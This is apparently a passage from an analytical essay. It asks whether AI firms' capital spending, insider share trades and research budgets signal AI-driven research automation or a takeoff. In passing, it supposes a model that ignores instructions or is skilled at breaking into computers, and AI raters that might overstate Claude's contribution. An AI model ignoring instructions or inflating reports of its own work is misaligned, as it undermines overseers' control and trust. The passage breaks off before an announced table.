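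Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports other statements from that week. Amy Hood said Microsoft would use "additional sources of funding when we believe it is attractive". Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the smaller AI cloud companies, because lenders had almost stopped funding firms with no other substantial revenue. Rivalry can't keep a company spending once nobody will lend to it, but the largest companies can still raise money.

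Any executive defending a large budget would probably describe underinvestment as the greater risk, whatever the real reason for the budget, so the companies' behaviour is better evidence than what their executives say.

### Do budgets follow rivals or customers?

If rivalry drives the spending, companies should raise their budgets after a competitor does, even if their own sales are disappointing. Events in July 2026 seem to fit at first. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised its spending forecast for the year by $15 billion on 22 July, a week before Microsoft, Meta and Amazon announced their results. Shares in the other hyperscalers fell along with Alphabet's. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) says investors were working out how much each company would have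 to spend to keep up.

Investors may have believed the companies were in a race, but Alphabet had its own reason to spend more. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that cloud revenue had grown 82%. The order of announcements is also poor evidence that one company's spending led another to spend more, because the companies report within days of each other every quarter and can't redo a $200 billion budget in a week.

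Amazon raised its 2026 budget by 10%, Alphabet by 11% and Meta by 12% between the February guidance that Buntz lists and October's, using the middle of each range. The increases are very similar even though the companies are in very different positions. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter, Amazon's rose 39%, and Meta has hardly any. Companies matching each other's spending would produce this pattern, but so would higher prices for memory and servers, which all three have to buy.

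In July, Goldman Sachs argued that competitive pressure could push the hyperscalers' 2027 capex above the $920 billion that analysts then expected, according to Barchart (2026). By autumn, the consensus forecast had passed $1 trillion. Either competitive pressure or stronger customer demand could explain the increase.

Signed contracts allow a more direct comparison of spending with demand. Heffernan (2026), in *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*, puts Alphabet's purchase commitments at $924 billion at the end of September and its cloud backlog, the amount customers have promised to pay, at $561 billion. Some of the $363 billion difference will support Google's search engine and its Gemini models, and the commitments may cover a longer period than the contracts. Alphabet has committed the rest in expectation of customers who haven't signed yet, or to stay ahead of rivals.

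A desire to impress shareholders is a poor explanation for the budgets of autumn 2026, because a manager who cared mainly about the share price in late October would have cut spending. In February, Gerut (2026) found that capex was lifting share prices when investors thought it justified. But by late October, Alphabet's shares had dropped as much as 13% after it reported heavy spending and negative free cash flow, while Microsoft's had risen more than 5% after it reported more cash than analysts expected, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Microsoft had also spent less than it planned that quarter, though UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) attributes this to late deliveries by suppliers.

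### How much of the announced capacity exists?

If companies make announcements mainly to impress people, we would expect them to announce far more than they finance, power and finish. The best-known announcement is Stargate, a joint project of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The partners promised in January 2025 to spend $500 billion over four years and to have 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

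Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the New Mexico site as under construction in September 2026 and projects that it will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips in late 2028. At Stargate Frontier in Texas, construction was well underway before the power plant had all its permits. The first permit covered less than half of what the campus needs, and the state approved the full plant only in November.

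OpenAI has meanwhile added to its plans by leasing a campus in August that matches Stargate's original target by itself (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). This appears to be the Ohio site that Nvidia is backing, where the first building should be ready in 2028 at the earliest.

SpaceX and Meta already operate large sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has run since January but only recently joined the public grid, according to Skidmore's *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (2026). Heffernan's *SpaceX: The Road to 10 Gigawatts* gives figures for several companies.

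| Site | Planned | Status in autumn 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2.6 GW of gas power | Under construction | Cleanview |
| OpenAI's leased campus | 10 GW | Leased in August | Deutscher |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.7 GW | More than 1.2 GW built; share in operation unclear | Skidmore |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 5 GW | 1.6 GW said to be live | Heffernan |

The Hyperion figure is doubtful because it would make that one site larger than SpaceX's entire fleet, which SpaceX reported at 1.4 gigawatts in June. SpaceX's figure counts every installed chip, so it may include some without power.

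A large gap between plans and working capacity is normal in a fast-growing industry. If a company doubles its capacity every year and needs two and a half years to build a site, its plans should total 5.7 times what it operates today, even if it finishes everything on time. Hyperion and Colossus 2 are well within that ratio. Musk's Terafab project, announced in March 2026 with an initial investment of $55 billion, far exceeds it, aiming to produce more than a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about 700 times SpaceX's June total.

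AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows 76 of 96 large sites operating in November 2026 and 20 under construction. A site may count as operating when only part of it runs, and the data may omit projects that were announced but never started. Still, companies are clearly building data centres as well as announcing them, which makes pure signalling unlikely. Deterrence and pre-emption also involve real data centres, so this test can't rule them out.

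### Does Meta spend as if it had cloud customers?

A cloud company that builds too much can rent out the surplus. Meta is not a major cloud provider, and Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* (2025) described its spending as riskier for that reason. If customer demand for cloud computing were the main cause of the boom, Meta should be spending much more cautiously than the cloud companies.

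Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to *Meta-Aktie* (2026). Alphabet's more than doubled, and Microsoft's rose by about 30%. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue. Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion, more than three years of revenue at that quarter's pace. It also says Meta is spending more to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

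Meta does use the computing itself, to choose posts and target advertisements. Its quarterly revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $53 billion annualized. If each dollar of capex requires 40 cents of revenue a year, as in the earlier example, that increase would support about $134 billion of capex, roughly Meta's budget for 2026. But this assumes that AI caused all of the growth, which is very unlikely. Meta must be spending some of the money for products that haven't earned it much yet, or out of fear of being left behind.

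Meta's published results also show its operating margin falling from 40% to 20%. About three-quarters of that fall seems to come from a $9.9 billion charge, mostly for a legal settlement, rather than from an arms race. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 35%.

### How a possible takeoff raises the prize

Companies that expect a takeoff have more reason to race. The 2025 paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* assumes AI companies believe that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) would almost amount to deciding humanity's fate. It argues that the advantage of being first makes companies spend more on research than they would without fierce competition.

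In the price-war version of the game, both companies lose 2 if both build, so one of them should drop out. But each company might also believe that building has a 10% chance of leading to a takeoff worth 100 to the winner, and that each has an even chance of winning if both build. This belief adds 5 to each company's expected profit, raising it from -2 to 3. Building is then better than holding back again, so both companies continue through a price war that would otherwise have driven one of them out, whether or not the takeoff ever happens.

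An outsider who sees both companies building can't tell whether they expect to earn 4 from ordinary customers or 3 because of a possible takeoff. Zuckerberg's 2025 remark fits both explanations, since he feared falling behind if superintelligence came early.

How companies treat their rivals may help to separate the two explanations. A company that believed the first to succeed would win everything should be reluctant to supply its competitors with computing. Yet SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models, rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and in June it agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google. Google lets Anthropic use Google's own chips, and Amazon plans to make its chips available outside its cloud in late 2027. These companies look more like ordinary suppliers than competitors in a race that only one can win. But they may need the money to build more,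 and Google and Amazon would share in Anthropic's success because they own part of it. Meta seems to keep more of its computing for itself, but a company without a large cloud business would probably do that whether or not it expected a takeoff.

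## What do insiders' trades and choices reveal?

Executives and researchers at AI companies see experimental results and customers' orders before outsiders do. If AI systems had started to do much of a laboratory's research, its staff would probably know long before it affected revenue. But their share sales are very weak evidence of this, because insiders often sell for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house or spreading their risk. Purchases, refusals to sell and choices that cost an insider money are better evidence of what the insider believes, though that belief may be wrong or unrelated to research automation.

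### Why purchases reveal more than sales

US law requires executives, directors and owners of more than 10% of a listed company to report their trades in its shares. Lakonishok and Lee, in *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001), examined about a million such trades from 1975 to 1995. They counted the trades that each company's managers made over six months and calculated

net purchase ratio = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales).

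The ratio is 1 if managers only bought and −1 if they only sold. The table shows how the shares performed over the following year, compared with shares in similar companies.

| Company size | Lowest ratios (most selling) | Highest ratios (most buying) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.9% | +3.1% |
| Medium | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| Large | +1.6% | −0.9% |

Managers' trades were most informative at small companies, mainly when managers bought shares. If at least three managers of a small company made large purchases and almost none sold, its shares returned about 7 percentage points more over the next year. Equally strong selling had no detectable effect. At large companies, shares did slightly better after managers had sold. Lakonishok and Lee doubt that insiders at a big technology company such as Microsoft have much of an advantage, because so many other investors follow it closely. Most AI capital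 spending comes from companies of this kind.

Managers have many reasons to sell shares, but few to buy them with their own money unless they expect the price to rise. Companies pay them partly in shares, so they sell far more than they buy. In Lakonishok and Lee's data, they sold $8.0 billion a year and bought $1.7 billion. They also tend to sell after the price has risen. The shares that managers sold most heavily had gained 40% over the previous year, compared with 14% for those they bought most heavily. So we should expect heavy selling at AI companies after several years of large gains, whether or not a takeoff is under way.

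Insiders can have good reason to sell shares they expect to do very well. Suppose an employee's entire wealth is $5 million of her company's shares, which will either double or halve in value within a year, with equal probability. On average, the shares will gain 25%. But if halving her wealth would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her, she does best by selling $2.5 million of the shares and holding the cash.

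### Routine sales and pre-arranged plans

Observers can try to filter out the sales that insiders make for ordinary reasons. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2010) classed insiders as routine traders if they had traded in the same calendar month for several years running, and as opportunistic traders otherwise. Routine traders made about 55% of all trades between 1986 and 2007, and copying them earned no reliable excess return. Buying what opportunistic traders bought and betting against what they sold earned 0.82% a month more than the risk would explain.

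More than half of this improvement came from sales, which earlier researchers had mostly found uninformative. That part of the result is less reliable than it looks, because it seems to come largely from shares that did unusually well after routine sales, and less from shares that fell after opportunistic ones.

Many executives now sell shares through pre-arranged plans, known as 10b5-1 plans after the US rule that governs them. The executive gives a broker written instructions when she has no important private information. If the broker later sells just before bad news, the plan gives her a defence against an insider trading charge. *Gaming the System*, by Larcker, Quinn and Tayan, examined 20,595 of these plans, under which executives sold $105 billion of shares between 2016 and 2020.

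Some executives apparently used the plans to avoid losses. If the first sale came within 30 days of adopting the plan, the shares did 2.5% worse than others in their industry over the next six months. If it came after 30 to 60 days, they did 1.5% worse, and after longer waits the shares showed no such pattern. About half the plans covered a single trade. When one of these plans also had a short wait, the shares did 4% worse, the largest gap. Executives could cancel a plan at any time, even if they knew that good news was coming.

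US regulators have since made executives wait at least 90 days after adopting a trading plan before selling under it. They also limit insiders to one single-trade plan in any twelve months, according to NASPP, an association for people who run employee share schemes. Planned sales can still be opportunistic. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that chief executives' planned sales were more opportunistic when they made up a larger part of the executive's wealth in the company. The plan's adoption date, the share of the executive's holding it covers and any earlier plans the executive cancelled are therefore worth checking.

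### What happened when dot-com lock-ups expired

When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period of about six months in which they can't sell theirs. Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* covers 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. In the month before a lock-up expired, an average of 0.8 insiders per company sold shares. In the following month the average was 4.0, and selling continued at nearly that rate for half a year.

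The shares fell by about 8.6% relative to an index of internet companies between ten trading days before lock-up expiry and ten days after. Ofek and Richardson also report a fall of about a third over six months for lock-ups that expired before the crash of March 2000. Most of that larger figure comes from comparing returns after expiry with those in the months before, when the shares beat the index by 0.23% a day. After expiry, they kept pace with the index.

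Ofek and Richardson think these sales helped burst the internet bubble. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups on almost $300 billion of shares had expired, so people who doubted the high prices could sell. Schultz (2008), in *Downward‐Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, disagrees. Internet shares lost 56% of their value in March and April 2000 whether or not their lock-ups had expired, and the number of lock-ups expiring on a given day had almost no effect on that day's returns. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* also finds little evidence that expiring lock-ups caused the reversal.

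The timing of the sales is weak evidence that insiders foresaw the crash. Many internet companies went public in late 1999, so their employees could not sell their shares until the spring of 2000, whatever they expected.

### The telecom executives who sold

Gary Winnick, the chairman of the fibre carrier Global Crossing, sold about $123 million of its shares in May 2001. Dougherty's *Billions Already Pocketed, Late Insider Sales Draw Ire* reports that insiders as a group sold $143 million that month, at $11.69 to $15.89 a share. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002) puts investors' losses at $54 billion.

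At a 2002 hearing, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives put Winnick's total stock sales at $734 million, while the Los Angeles Times' *Reaction Mixed to $25-Million Offer* gives more than $600 million. Winnick told Congress that nobody had informed him of the company's worsening finances before the May sale, although other executives had been warning about weak revenue that spring. In the Los Angeles Times' *Global Chairman Defends Sale of Stock*, he blames the bankruptcy on an industry-wide catastrophe.

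The May sale by Global Crossing's chairman covered 10% of his holding, according to the Associated Press' *Global Crossing Chairman Denies Inside Information* (2002). He kept shares then worth about $1.1 billion, which soon lost nearly all their value. Someone who knew bankruptcy was eight months away would have wanted to sell much more, although a chairman can't sell everything without frightening buyers. It seems more likely that he didn't foresee the collapse and had, at most, heard about a bad year.

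Tracking insiders' share sales would not have helped much with timing either. Dougherty reports that Global Crossing's insiders sold billions of dollars of shares during its three and a half years as a listed company, and that they sold more slowly once the price began to fall. Anyone who treated heavy selling as a warning would have worried for years, only to become less worried shortly before the company collapsed.

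The company's internal messages revealed far more. In June 2000, one of its sales executives wrote that her biggest concern about Qwest, another carrier, was "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". Outsiders saw the message only after the bankruptcy, when congressional investigators obtained it.

Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, sold about $100 million of shares in the first five months of 2001. In 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for the $52 million he sold in April and May, and acquitted him on 23 counts over $49 million of earlier sales, CFO reports. The sales behind the acquittals took place between January and March, according to the appeal ruling quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2008). To outsiders in 2001, the two sets of sales would have looked much the same. Even with Qwest's internal documents and a sixteen-day trial, the jury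 took six days to decide.

Judges found the case difficult too. The ABA Journal's *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO* reports that a defence economist was due to testify that Nacchio's pattern of sales didn't suggest inside information. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and an appeals panel overturned the conviction for that reason in March 2008. The full court reinstated it by five votes to four in February 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Later that year, judges ordered that his six-year sentence and the amount he had to forfeit be recalculated, according to JURIST's *Tenth Circuit rules ex-Qwest CEO Nacchio improperly sentenced* (2009).

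The private information in the case was also quite narrow. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written for Nacchio, Mahoney, Ballenger and Seltzer (2009) describe it as internal forecasts and early results suggesting that Qwest might miss its 2001 revenue target. Even an illegal sale may therefore show only that an executive expected one company to have a bad year. An executive at an AI company who sold on private information could just as well be reacting to the loss of a large customer, which wouldn't tell us anything about automated research.

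### Share sales at AI companies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sold six million of the company's shares for about $1 billion between June and October 2025, but the sales provide almost no information about his confidence in the company. He sold under a pre-arranged plan that he had adopted in March and Nvidia had disclosed in a quarterly report. The sales covered less than 1% of his holding. Nvidia's share price rose by about 40% between his first sale and his last, so he would have made more by waiting.

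CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, listed in March 2025, and its main lock-up ended that August. The shares fell by about a third in the two days before it ended, just after the company reported a larger loss than analysts expected. Insiders and early investors then sold more than $1 billion of shares. Unlike Huang's sales, many of these were discretionary. But the sellers had been unable to sell for months, their shares were worth more than twice the listing price, and CoreWeave had a lot of debt. They could easily have wanted to own less of the company even if they firmly believed in AI.

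OpenAI and Anthropic have let employees sell shares privately, in rounds where the company sets the price and conditions. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so more than a third of the allowance went unused. Declining to sell is almost equivalent to buying for people with most of their wealth in one company. The unused allowance therefore suggests that many of them expected the price to rise, though some may have been avoiding a tax bill. It doesn't show whether they were counting on automated research or on more subscribers.

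In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let each employee sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. Limits like these make it hard to infer what employees think from how much they sell, because someone who wanted to sell everything and someone who only wanted to buy a house might both sell the maximum.

If Anthropic's insiders are under a standard six-month lock-up after its November 2026 listing, most of them can't sell until about mid-May 2027, and heavy selling after that date would be normal. Some employees have also pledged shares to charity, which gives them another reason to sell. Insiders buying more shares on the open market would be more surprising.

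An insider who thinks a takeoff is plausible may still sell shares. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that automated research will make a share worth $600, and that otherwise it will be worth $100. The share's expected value is then $200, so the researcher should sell if enthusiastic investors are paying $250. A colleague who considers a takeoff impossible but expects revenue to double might hold. Insiders' trades depend on how their beliefs compare with the share price, so we can't infer those beliefs from the trades alone.

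### Companies' costly choices

Companies also make choices that would be expensive if their private expectations were wrong. For example, Anthropic has committed to a minimum amount of spending with Amazon and can't easily back out. Its agreement with SpaceX is much weaker evidence of what it expects, because Anthropic can reportedly cancel it at short notice from 2027.

A ten-year contract fits steady customer demand at least as well as it fits a takeoff. A laboratory that expected a takeoff within two years would care mostly about getting chips immediately and would pay extra for them. Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals in the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with that expectation, but a company with customers waiting would do the same.

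A company may sell new shares because its managers think they are overpriced, or because it has a good use for the money even if the shares are too cheap. Lakonishok and Lee cite a 1995 finding by Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter that companies tend to do badly for a long time after selling additional shares, perhaps because managers sell when investors are too optimistic. But if a laboratory sells 5% of itself and spends the money on computing, its existing owners gain as long as the computing raises the company's value by more than about 5.3%. Managers who expected a takeoff would probably expect a much larger increase.

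Laboratories have kept hiring researchers, which makes it unlikely that AI systems do all the research but doesn't rule out their doing half of it. If an AI system could do a researcher's whole job for a tenth of the salary, a laboratory would have little reason to recruit. But if it could do only the coding and data analysis, each researcher could direct more experiments and would be worth more to the company, so hiring would rise.

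Laboratories also delayed releases and paused training during 2026. A pause can reduce a company's sales and let rivals catch up, so it is more convincing than a statement of concern. But a laboratory might pause because a model ignores instructions or is too good at breaking into computers, and neither would show that the model can design a useful experiment. A belief that a takeoff was close could make managers more likely to pause, because they would have more to fear from a dangerous system, or less likely, because they would lose more if a rival got ahead. A short pause may also cost little if the idle chips can serve customers in the meantime.

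### Staff who warn or leave

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They are closer to the research than shareholders are, and criticising an employer's plans carries some risk. The significance of the number depends on how many people could have signed. It would be 11% of 10,000 laboratory staff, but Alphabet alone has more than 180,000 employees, most of whom have never trained a model. Signatures from people who run experiments would be much better evidence than those of advertising salespeople.

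The 1,100 signatories share offices, friends and reading, so their opinions aren't independent. Some may have seen AI systems take over part of their own work. Others may have extrapolated from published results, as an outsider could, or may worry about misuse that is possible without further progress.

An Anthropic researcher reportedly left before the shares promised to him had vested, or become his property. That costs far more than signing a letter, so if his main concern was the danger of AI, he very probably meant what he said. He could also have been exhausted, had a better offer or doubted that the shares would keep their value. One departure is also weak evidence of what a whole company knows, because in a workforce of thousands somebody with strong views will leave in most years.

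Colleagues who stayed may still have agreed with him. They had salaries and unvested shares to lose, and some may have thought they could do more good from inside. Similarly, the network engineers who knew that the telecom traffic claim was false did not say so publicly.

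## Do the laboratories' research budgets show automation at work?

The laboratories' budgets show that AI systems help a lot with research, but they don't show that automation has changed where most of the money goes. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) did far more of their research in August 2026 than at the start of the year. But running those agents probably accounts for only a few percent of OpenAI's costs, and neither company has published the breakdown of research spending that outsiders would need to test the effect of automation properly.

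### Why automation should move money from wages to chips

An AI experiment needs chips, but it also needs someone to think of it, write the code, watch for faults and interpret the results. A researcher who costs her laboratory $1 million a year might have time for 100 experiments, each using $20,000 of computing. More chips would be of little use to her, because she has no time to plan more experiments. If AI agents wrote and monitored the code for $100,000 a year, she might run 200 experiments. The extra chips would then be worth buying, so automation would have raised the return on research computing.

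Her computing bill rises from $2 million to $4.1 million while her pay stays the same, so computing grows from 67% to 80% of the total. Almost all the added spending goes to experiments. Research inference, the computing that runs the agents themselves, is only 2% of the total. A laboratory could therefore get a lot of help from AI while spending little on research inference.

Higher wages can hide the change. If her laboratory had to double her pay to stop a rival from hiring her, computing's share would fall back to 67%.

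### The capital share and its blind spot

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that laboratories report the share of their research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = cost of research computing / total cost of research.

This share should rise as AI systems take over work from people. But it also rises for other reasons, and it can stay flat while the laboratory grows quickly. The table, in billions of dollars, starts with a hypothetical laboratory that spends $3 billion on wages and $7 billion on research computing, of which $0.1 billion is research inference.

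| What changes | Wages | Training and experiments | Research inference | Capital share | Research inference as a share of all research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 70% | 1% |
| Everything doubles | 6 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 70% | 1% |
| Computing triples, for larger experiments | 3 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 87.5% | 0.4% |
| Computing triples, for AI researchers | 3 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 87.5% | 59% |
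| Computing costs 35% more | 3 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 76% | 1% |

A laboratory that triples its computing reaches a capital share of 87.5% whether it runs larger experiments or uses AI systems as researchers. A rise in chip rents also increases the share, even if the research stays the same. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add that a company could be wasting computing. They suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the laboratory uses its chips.

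They also suggest comparing research inference with the inference that serves customers. If both grow fivefold, the laboratory is probably just getting bigger. If research inference grows fivefold while customer inference doubles, the laboratory has probably handed more of its research to AI.

Research inference measures how much computing agents use, not how good their work is. A laboratory that tells its staff to use agents for everything will report a lot of it, even if the agents' work is poor. Research inference is also hard to separate from training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded for the successful ones, and much of the computing goes to generating those attempts, which is inference. Two laboratories that classify this computing differently could report very different shares for the same work.

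### How laboratories divide their research computing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for public data on each part of a laboratory's research spending and finds none on the share that goes to research inference. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. AI agents did little research in 2024, so a laboratory can spend most of its research computing on experiments without having automated much.

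In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.5% to 50%, which would be a major change in how the laboratory uses its computing, or from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the budget. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inference still costs much less than people or experiments.

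Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show how much of its computing was used to run AI researchers either, but the company can apparently work this out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing for Anthropic's AI research and about 12% of the computing for its AI-driven research. To calculate the 12%, Anthropic must have estimated how much computing its AI-driven research used. Dividing that estimate by its total research computing would give a figure close to the share missing from the prospectus.

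### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These amounts are based on the API prices that outside customers pay, so they probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI. But if OpenAI could have sold the same computing to customers, they are a fair measure of the revenue it gives up.

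Some reports say that the heaviest users cost $2.5 million a year. OpenAI gives no yearly figure, but $7,000 a day comes to $2.56 million over 365 days, or $1.75 million over 250 working days. One in ten researchers uses more than $7,000 a day, so that figure isn't an upper limit. Reports have also exaggerated other parts of OpenAI's post. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems, but OpenAI says that attendance fell on several teams and only one stopped the sessions.

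The two published figures allow a rough estimate of the total. If half the staff use at least $600 of inference a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940. OpenAI doesn't say how many people this covers. If it covers 2,000 people who average $2,000 a day, their agents would use about $1.5 billion of inference a year at API prices, or less than 2% of OpenAI's costs at their reported third-quarter pace. Even if that were five times as high, research inference would make up less than a tenth of those costs. It therefore can't be the main reason OpenAI needs so much computing, although these figures leave out the cost of any experiments the agents may start.

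That could change quickly. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use, which was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. If spending on agents quadrupled every two months for another six months, the estimated $1.5 billion would grow to more than OpenAI's total current costs. Either the growth will slow sharply or the change will become obvious in OpenAI's accounts. Willison guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In that case, some of the increase may reflect a higher price per token.

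OpenAI also reports that its research organisation got 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Tunguz (2026) points out that a machine can work around the clock, which amounts to three workdays a day, so OpenAI's figure is equivalent to about one agent per person running nonstop. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieve.

Agents also still needed help in the six months before the post, when people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but its computing supply had also grown a lot, which would let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

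OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and deciding to abandon a research direction takes far fewer tokens than writing a program, so planning would have a low share even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI does say that people still set its research priorities.

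### Anthropic's 26% index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. According to Mint, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

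The scale comes from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5. OpenAI sorted its tokens into the same categories, but its results aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic rates who leads the work and OpenAI counts how much text the agents write.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal messages and documents. It admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might overstate Claude's contribution or miss thinking that people did not write down.

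The index can also exaggerate sudden change. If a quarter of the research tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all up to AL4, raising the index by 25 percentage points even though Claude had become only slightly more useful. The rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that Claude's role has grown, but much weaker evidence of how fast it grew.

### Does the research itself go faster?

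The slowest steps in research largely limit how much it can speed up. Suppose Anthropic's percentages were shares of the time research used to take. If Claude did its 26% instantly, people did the next 64% one and a half times as fast with its help, and the last 10% took as long as before, the research would take 53% of the old time. That would make it 1.9 times as fast, even though AI had a part in 90% of it.

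This is close to Anthropic's own description. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as in 2018–2024. Anthropic warned in its November prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress, so the August assessment may already be out of date.

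Measures of output show a much larger change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer adds about eight times as much code as in 2024. But people have to check the code, and human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Research could therefore be less than twice as fast even with eight times as much code.

Staff surveys give results in between. Anthropic's staff estimated in one survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers more widely and got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR says its research shows that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. METR also objects that Anthropic's report overlooks how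 much research could speed up before AI can do all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR comparison of how much agents and people can speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for the same money. METR estimated from interviews with people who had done this work that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found some improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. After that, spending another $10,000 on people should still produce a speed-up of about 4%, while spending it on agents would produce very little.

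If other research tasks are similar, laboratories will soon run out of useful work for agents on each problem, and research inference won't keep growing as it did in the summer of 2026. But METR's agent curve comes from one run on one task. METR published it in July, before OpenAI released Astra, and a better model might keep finding improvements for longer.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

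Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, built a model to estimate whether AI's help with research could keep AI progress accelerating. They define research effort as the total quantity of people, experiments and research inference that a laboratory buys, each weighted by its share of spending. Because spending is price times quantity,

growth in research effort = growth in research spending − growth in input prices.

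The growth rates are logarithmic, so a tripling counts as ln 3, or 1.10. Suppose a laboratory triples its research spending, with 70% going to computing and the rest to wages, which rise 20%. If computing gets 30% cheaper, research effort rises about 3.6-fold. If computing gets 35% more expensive, as some rental figures for 2026 suggest, effort rises only 2.3-fold. Outsiders can't tell which case applies without knowing what laboratories pay for computing. Cunningham and colleagues find that no existing price index suits AI research.

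The threshold comes from following the effect of one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score:

- A more capable model makes research more productive, which has the same effect as a larger research effort.
- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. (Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model of a given capability needs half as much computing to train.) So 1% more effort should eventually give about 1% more efficiency.
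- A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- To produce another whole point, the first point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

If each point raises productivity by more than that, it leads to more than one further point, and progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. They estimate that Claude has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. If that is right, the gain is about 9% per point.

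At 9%, one point leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on until the effect dies out, for a total of about 2.3 points. So a laboratory can be well short of self-sustaining acceleration and still progress much faster because of AI.

Both the 15% and the 9% are very uncertain. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

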